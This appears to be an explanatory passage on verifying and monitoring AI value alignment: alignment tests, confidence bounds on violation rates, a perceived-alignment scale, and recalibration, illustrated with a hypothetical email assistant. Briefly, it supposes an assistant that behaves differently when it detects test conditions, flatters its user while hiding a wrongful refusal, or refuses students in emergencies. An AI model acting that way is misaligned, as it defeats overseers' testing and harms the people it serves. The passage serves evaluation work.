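The conditions in the last column come from subtracting the worse reply's scores from the better reply's. In the emergency, granting scores 7 points higher on care and 7 points lower on consistency, so the assistant prefers it only if 7c − 7k is above zero.

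The next step is to remove redundant questions. An assistant that meets the first two conditions puts less than 2.4 times as much weight on care as on consistency, so it must also meet the third. The developers can therefore drop the question about the cold and ask only about the emergency and the laptop. An assistant with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would fail on the laptop. One with weights of 0.65 and 0.35 would pass, which is the correct result because it makes the same three decisions as the supervisor even though its weights differ from hers.

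With only two values, two questions would be enough, however many kinds of request there were. Each condition sets an upper or lower limit on c relative to k, and only the tightest limit on each side matters.

For tasks with many steps, Brown and colleagues replace the scores with Φ(s, a), the total of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the person's best policy. Later steps count somewhat less. The agent's weights w then have to satisfy

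w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

for every state s, every best action a and every worse action b. A standard technique called linear programming finds the conditions that the others already imply.

In one example, a robot crosses an island to reach a goal worth 50 points. It loses 1 point for each step on land and 50 for each step in water. Two questions are enough to test its behaviour across the whole island. One tests whether the robot would rather finish than keep walking, and the other whether it would rather walk on land than enter the water.

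The agent can answer by reporting its weights directly, which takes one question, or by reporting the rewards of enough states for the tester to calculate the weights. It can also say which of two trajectories it prefers. This preference has to be strict, because an agent that gives everything a weight of zero is indifferent between all actions, so both the supervisor's decisions and the opposite ones would be optimal under the agent's reward function.

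### What a pass guarantees

Under the method's assumptions, an agent that passes is exactly aligned in the environment the test was built for. It will take one of the person's best actions in every state, including states that no question mentioned. Each assumption could fail for the supervisor's assistant:

| Assumption | How the assistant could pass and still act wrongly |
|---|---|
| The tester knows the person's reward function | The developers estimated her weights wrongly, so the "right" answers are wrong |
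| The person and the agent both use weighted sums of the same known features | The assistant also gives weight to clearing the inbox quickly, which no question tests |
| The agent acts optimally on a single reward function | One part of the assistant answers the questions and another part sends the emails |
| The agent will work in the environment that the test describes | The supervisor moves to a department where far more students appeal |

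Brown and colleagues consider the shared features their biggest assumption. They defend it by arguing that the features can be very complex, that a neural network could learn them, and that robots can increasingly detect when their features don't explain what a person does. These points make the method more widely applicable, but they don't help with a feature that influences the agent and that the tester has never thought of, such as whether an email mentions a hospital.

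More surprisingly, they also prove that if the tester can build artificial environments, two are enough to verify approximate alignment across all environments with the same states and rewards. In each state of the two artificial environments, the robot can either stay there permanently or take a gamble that leads to the best state or the worst one.

Suppose the person rates a state at 0.6, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. In one environment the gamble has a 55% chance of reaching the best state, so the robot should stay. In the other it has a 65% chance, so the robot should gamble. A robot that does both must rate the state between 0.55 and 0.65.

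The two questions require many answers, though, because each one asks for the robot's choice in every state. With a million states, the tester would need two million choices. The result still assumes that the robot acts optimally on one reward function.

### When the tester can only watch

Without that last assumption, nobody can prove exact alignment by watching a finite number of actions. Brown and colleagues prove this by considering a robot that acts at random. However many times the tester observes it, it may have chosen correctly every time by chance.

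They therefore tried three shortcuts, each time asking the robot for its action in selected states. The first uses *critical states*, where the best action is much better than the average one. The second uses states along routes that would be especially useful for teaching the reward function. The third uses the states that the conditions come from, after removing redundant conditions.

On simulated grids, questions about weights or trajectories caught every misaligned agent. The shortcut tests sometimes passed one, though the test based on teaching routes rarely did. The critical-state test also got longer as the grid grew, even when the reward function stayed equally simple, because many critical states are important for the same reason.

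People usually can't write down their reward function. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues inferred it from a person's comparisons, then turned those comparisons into an alignment test, leaving out any in which the person's preference was too slight to matter. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 comparisons.

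With real preferences, the best accuracy was 72%. Guessing would score about 50%, because the researchers had aimed for a set in which about half the reward functions were aligned. They supplied the preferences themselves. They also counted a reward function as aligned if one trajectory it produced looked reasonable, a procedure they call "unjustified" because it ignores situations that a sensible driver rarely reaches. The pilot shows that the method can run on human answers, but gives little evidence of how well it would certify a car.

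*Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) addresses the problem for robots that learn to navigate. It notes that checking a policy in every state is often impossible for tasks such as driving, and points to eight sanity checks for human-designed reward functions.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, likewise propose a measure of whether a reward function captures a person's preferences. Such checks can catch a bad reward function before anyone trains on it, but they can't show what a system learned from a good one. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past its coin even though its reward function was good. Wilde and Alonso-Mora, in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, argue that common measures of reward learning can fail to show how good the resulting behaviour is.

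### How much a clean record proves

Testers who can't prove that the assistant is exactly aligned can still estimate how often it violates the supervisor's values. If it does so in a fraction v of cases, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent cases is (1 − v)ⁿ. For v = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if testers see no violations in 300 independent cases, they can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%.

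| Independent cases without a violation | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A violation rate of 1% might be acceptable for clumsy wording but not for refusing students in a crisis. If the assistant sends 2,000 replies a year, that rate would allow 20 violations. One violation among the 300 cases would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6%.

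The cases also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 emails came from 30 students who each wrote ten times about the same problem. If the assistant treats all ten alike, the developers have in effect tested only 30 cases, and the limit is 9.5%.

The limit applies only to cases like those in the sample. Suppose one request in 500 concerns a family emergency, and the assistant refuses all of them. Its overall violation rate is 0.2%, well within the limit. A random sample of 300 requests has a 55% chance of containing no emergencies (0.998³⁰⁰), so the assistant would probably pass.

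The developers should therefore test emergencies separately, inventing some if they have too few real ones. Even if the system handled twenty emergencies without a violation, its violation rate in emergencies could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Brown and colleagues' critical states can help developers choose which groups to test separately, since a wrong action does the most harm in those states.

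Testing more cases does not help if the assistant behaves differently when it is being tested. A copied inbox may contain clues that it is a test, such as students who never reply or emails that all arrive in the same minute. If the assistant's behaviour depends on such clues, 3,000 clean cases show only how it behaves when those clues are present. The developers can make the test more realistic and compare its results with a random sample of real replies. They can also add or remove suspected clues and see whether the assistant's behaviour changes, but only for clues they have thought of.

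### Studies of people working with the system

People respond to what a system does, but tests like these treat the person as a judge who stays the same. Two studies looked at people and agents together.

Sanneman and Shah's 2023 study concerned how to measure whether a person and an agent share a reward function when nobody can observe the person's directly. As Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, a doctoral thesis, explains, they proposed four measures and tested them in an experiment with human participants. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which measurements rise and fall together. It pointed to two components:

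- *Feature alignment* is how similar the person's reward features and weights are to the agent's.
- *Policy alignment* is how similarly the person and the agent would act under a given reward function.

An assistant's values could match a supervisor's without its behaviour matching, or the reverse. It might weigh care and consistency exactly as the supervisor does but refuse where she would compromise, because it doesn't know that she can offer a shorter extension. Testing its replies would reveal this, but comparing weights would not. In the simulated Shanghai road network, by contrast, the estimated weights were wrong, and watching a driver's routes would not have revealed it. That error could start to matter if the roads changed.

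Sanneman also tested ways of explaining an agent's reward function to people. Direct and complete explanations gave people more information but increased their workload. Simplified explanations were a promising compromise if they suited the task and the user. For example, an auditor with a week for the job might want all the reward function's weights, while the supervisor might do better with three example decisions.

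*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) studied what happens when a robot's goal differs from its user's. Fifty-one people used a joystick to guide a robotic arm clearing two bottles off a table. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better choice for the robot. They each did the task three times with one of three robots.

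| Robot | People | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: always goes for the better bottle | 18 | Best performance, lowest trust |
| Adaptive: pushes for the better bottle but gives way to people who insist | 16 | 9 people went along with it in the last round, and 12 in at least one round |
| Obedient: follows the person's choice | 17 | 15 people kept to their own bottle in every round |

The adaptive robot estimated how likely its user was to switch. It earned 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the other, and lost 0.32 points for each step on which it seemed to be working against the user. Four steps of disagreement therefore lost it more than the one point it gained by taking the better bottle, so it gave way to users it expected not to switch.

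People rated their trust in the adaptive robot at 3.94 out of 5 on average, significantly higher than for the fixed robot. The adaptive and obedient robots' ratings did not differ significantly, although with groups of 16 and 17 people the study could have missed a modest difference. The researchers had warned people in the adaptive and obedient groups that the robot might not follow their inputs. If the fixed robot's users had no such warning, surprise may partly explain their lower trust.

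This study examined a system's behaviour but didn't test it against people's values. The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, so most participants probably had no strong reason for their choice and lost nothing by giving it up. The researchers decided which bottle was better. The same method could help an assistant talk its user out of a real mistake, or steer her towards whatever its developers preferred. People had about as much trust in a robot that often changed their minds as in one that obeyed them, so an evaluator can't tell from their trust which of these is happening.

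### Measuring perceived alignment

Hegemann and colleagues wanted to measure users' views of alignment more directly than a trust questionnaire does. Their *Perceived Value Alignment Scale* measures how far a user believes that a system's behaviour fits the user's own values. People rate its 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The researchers collected 1,429 statements from existing questionnaires, then reworded them and removed repeats and irrelevant ones to get 274. Seven experts rated how relevant these were, which left 106. Each person in a large group then saw one of six scenarios, such as a household robot at work or a chatbot planning a trip, and rated all 106 statements. The paper gives the size of this group as both 607 and 601. The researchers removed 88 careless responses and analysed 518, so 607 is more likely to be right.

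The answers formed two factors, and a second sample of 259 people confirmed them:

- *Value understanding* has eight statements about whether the system grasps what matters to the user, such as "[This system/agent] can put itself in my shoes."
- *Value manifestation* has five statements about whether its actions reflect what matters to the user, such as "[This system/agent] led me away from what I wanted." Disagreeing with these raises the score.

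The researchers average each group of statements and report the two scores separately as well as together. A system that scores high on understanding and low on manifestation may correctly identify what the user wants but lack the permission or ability to do it. A system with the opposite scores may act well but explain its actions badly.

To check that the scale responds to behaviour, they compared better and worse versions of two systems, using answers from 658 people. One was a self-driving car that turned left either carefully or riskily. The other was a travel assistant that either planned a budget trip to London, England, or ignored the budget and mistakenly planned a trip to London, Ontario. The table gives the differences as *Cohen's d*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

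| Comparison | Understanding | Manifestation |
|---|---|---|
| Careful or risky car | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Right or wrong London | 0.45 | 0.96 |

Both scores fell when the system behaved badly, but the manifestation score fell much more. People seem to judge what a system does partly separately from what it understands, a distinction evaluators need.

However, the wording of the statements may exaggerate the separation. All five manifestation statements are negative, and none of the eight understanding statements is. People answer negative statements somewhat differently regardless of topic, and this alone can make those statements form a group. A version with positive and negative statements in both groups would show whether the wording has this effect. The scale also still needs testing on people who use a system for their own purposes, because these participants watched or read about someone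 else's interaction.

Even a perfect measure of a user's perception can overstate or understate how aligned the system's behaviour is. The supervisor may give her assistant top marks because it writes warmly and tells her that it has dealt with everything, when she hasn't seen the email in which it refused a student in an emergency. She may also give it low marks for granting an extension that looks unjustified, though she would agree with the decision if she read the hospital letter attached to the request.

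*Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems* (McVay and de Visser, 2025) argues that evaluators need to find out both whether aligned systems are better for their users and whether users trust them more. The supervisor's ratings measure only trust.

Hegemann and colleagues suggest that developers might train systems on the scale, but warn that this may teach a system only to appear to understand the user. They recommend combining the scale with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression. Comparing the two kinds of measure is most informative when their results conflict. If the supervisor's ratings rise while independent checks find more violations, the assistant has become better at pleasing her. If her ratings fall while the checks still find no violations, the assistant may need to explain itself better, or the checks may be missing something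 she cares about.

### Monitoring and recalibration

A test covers one version of the assistant, one user and one period. The developers may update the language model, give the assistant access to the student database or change its instructions. The supervisor may change her mind, and students may start to write differently once they learn which words get results. After a substantial change to the assistant, the 300 clean cases are evidence about the earlier version, so the developers need to run the test again.

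Between tests, a supervisor can check a random sample of real decisions. If a change causes violations in 5% of replies and she reviews 20 random replies a week, she has a 64% chance of seeing at least one violation in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks. If that is too slow for serious cases, the assistant can hold every refusal that mentions an emergency until she has approved it.

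Complaints are a poor substitute for random checks because a student who wrongly gets an extension will not complain. A student who is wrongly refused one may complain, but a student in real trouble may just give up.

When a check finds a violation, the developers need to know what to recalibrate. For this they should keep a record of what the estimate predicted the supervisor would want, as well as what the assistant did:

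| Estimate predicted | Assistant did | Supervisor wants | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Refuse | Grant | The assistant didn't act on the estimate |
| Refuse | Refuse | Grant | The estimate was wrong or is out of date |
| Grant | Grant | Refuse | The estimate was wrong or is out of date |

To tell a wrong estimate from an outdated one, the developers can show her a few old cases again. If she now disagrees with her earlier decisions more often than ordinary inconsistency would explain, her priorities may have changed. Before updating the estimate, they should ask whether the assistant caused the change and whether she is happy with it. Otherwise an assistant that has made her more impatient with students would get credit for matching her impatience.

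Every correction can cause new errors. For example, putting extra weight on care made the assistant grant a minor request that the supervisor had refused. After each correction, the developers should rerun the old tests and add the case that failed. They also need new cases each time, because an assistant repeatedly corrected on the same 300 cases will eventually pass them however it behaves in other cases. After a serious violation, they should limit what the assistant can do on its own until it passes the tests.

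The table sets out the claims developers might make about an assistant, from the list of values to its behaviour over time. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The list covers the values that matter | The user has reviewed it, including for situations missing from her records, and it can explain her new decisions and reasons | She names a missing value, or the list can explain some of her decisions only as mistakes |
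| The estimate captures her priorities | Choices and reasons from cases where her values conflict, and a choice model that allows for her mistakes | Different priorities fit the data equally well but lead to different decisions, or her answers depend on how the assistant words its questions |
| The estimate passes validation | It predicts her decisions on new kinds of case and later dates, clearly beats a model of the average user, and comes close to the limit set by her own consistency | It does no better than the average-user model, is overconfident, or describes her no better than someone else's profile does |
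| The assistant's behaviour matches her values | Complete records of its actions in realistic conditions, on enough independent cases, with separate tests of rare and serious ones and judgements she made before seeing its replies | A serious violation, test cases that the developers also used in training, or different behaviour when the assistant is being tested |
| Its behaviour keeps matching them | Random checks of real decisions, and new tests after changes to the assistant, the user or the setting | More violations over time, tests older than the latest major change, or changes in her values that the assistant caused and she would have rejected |
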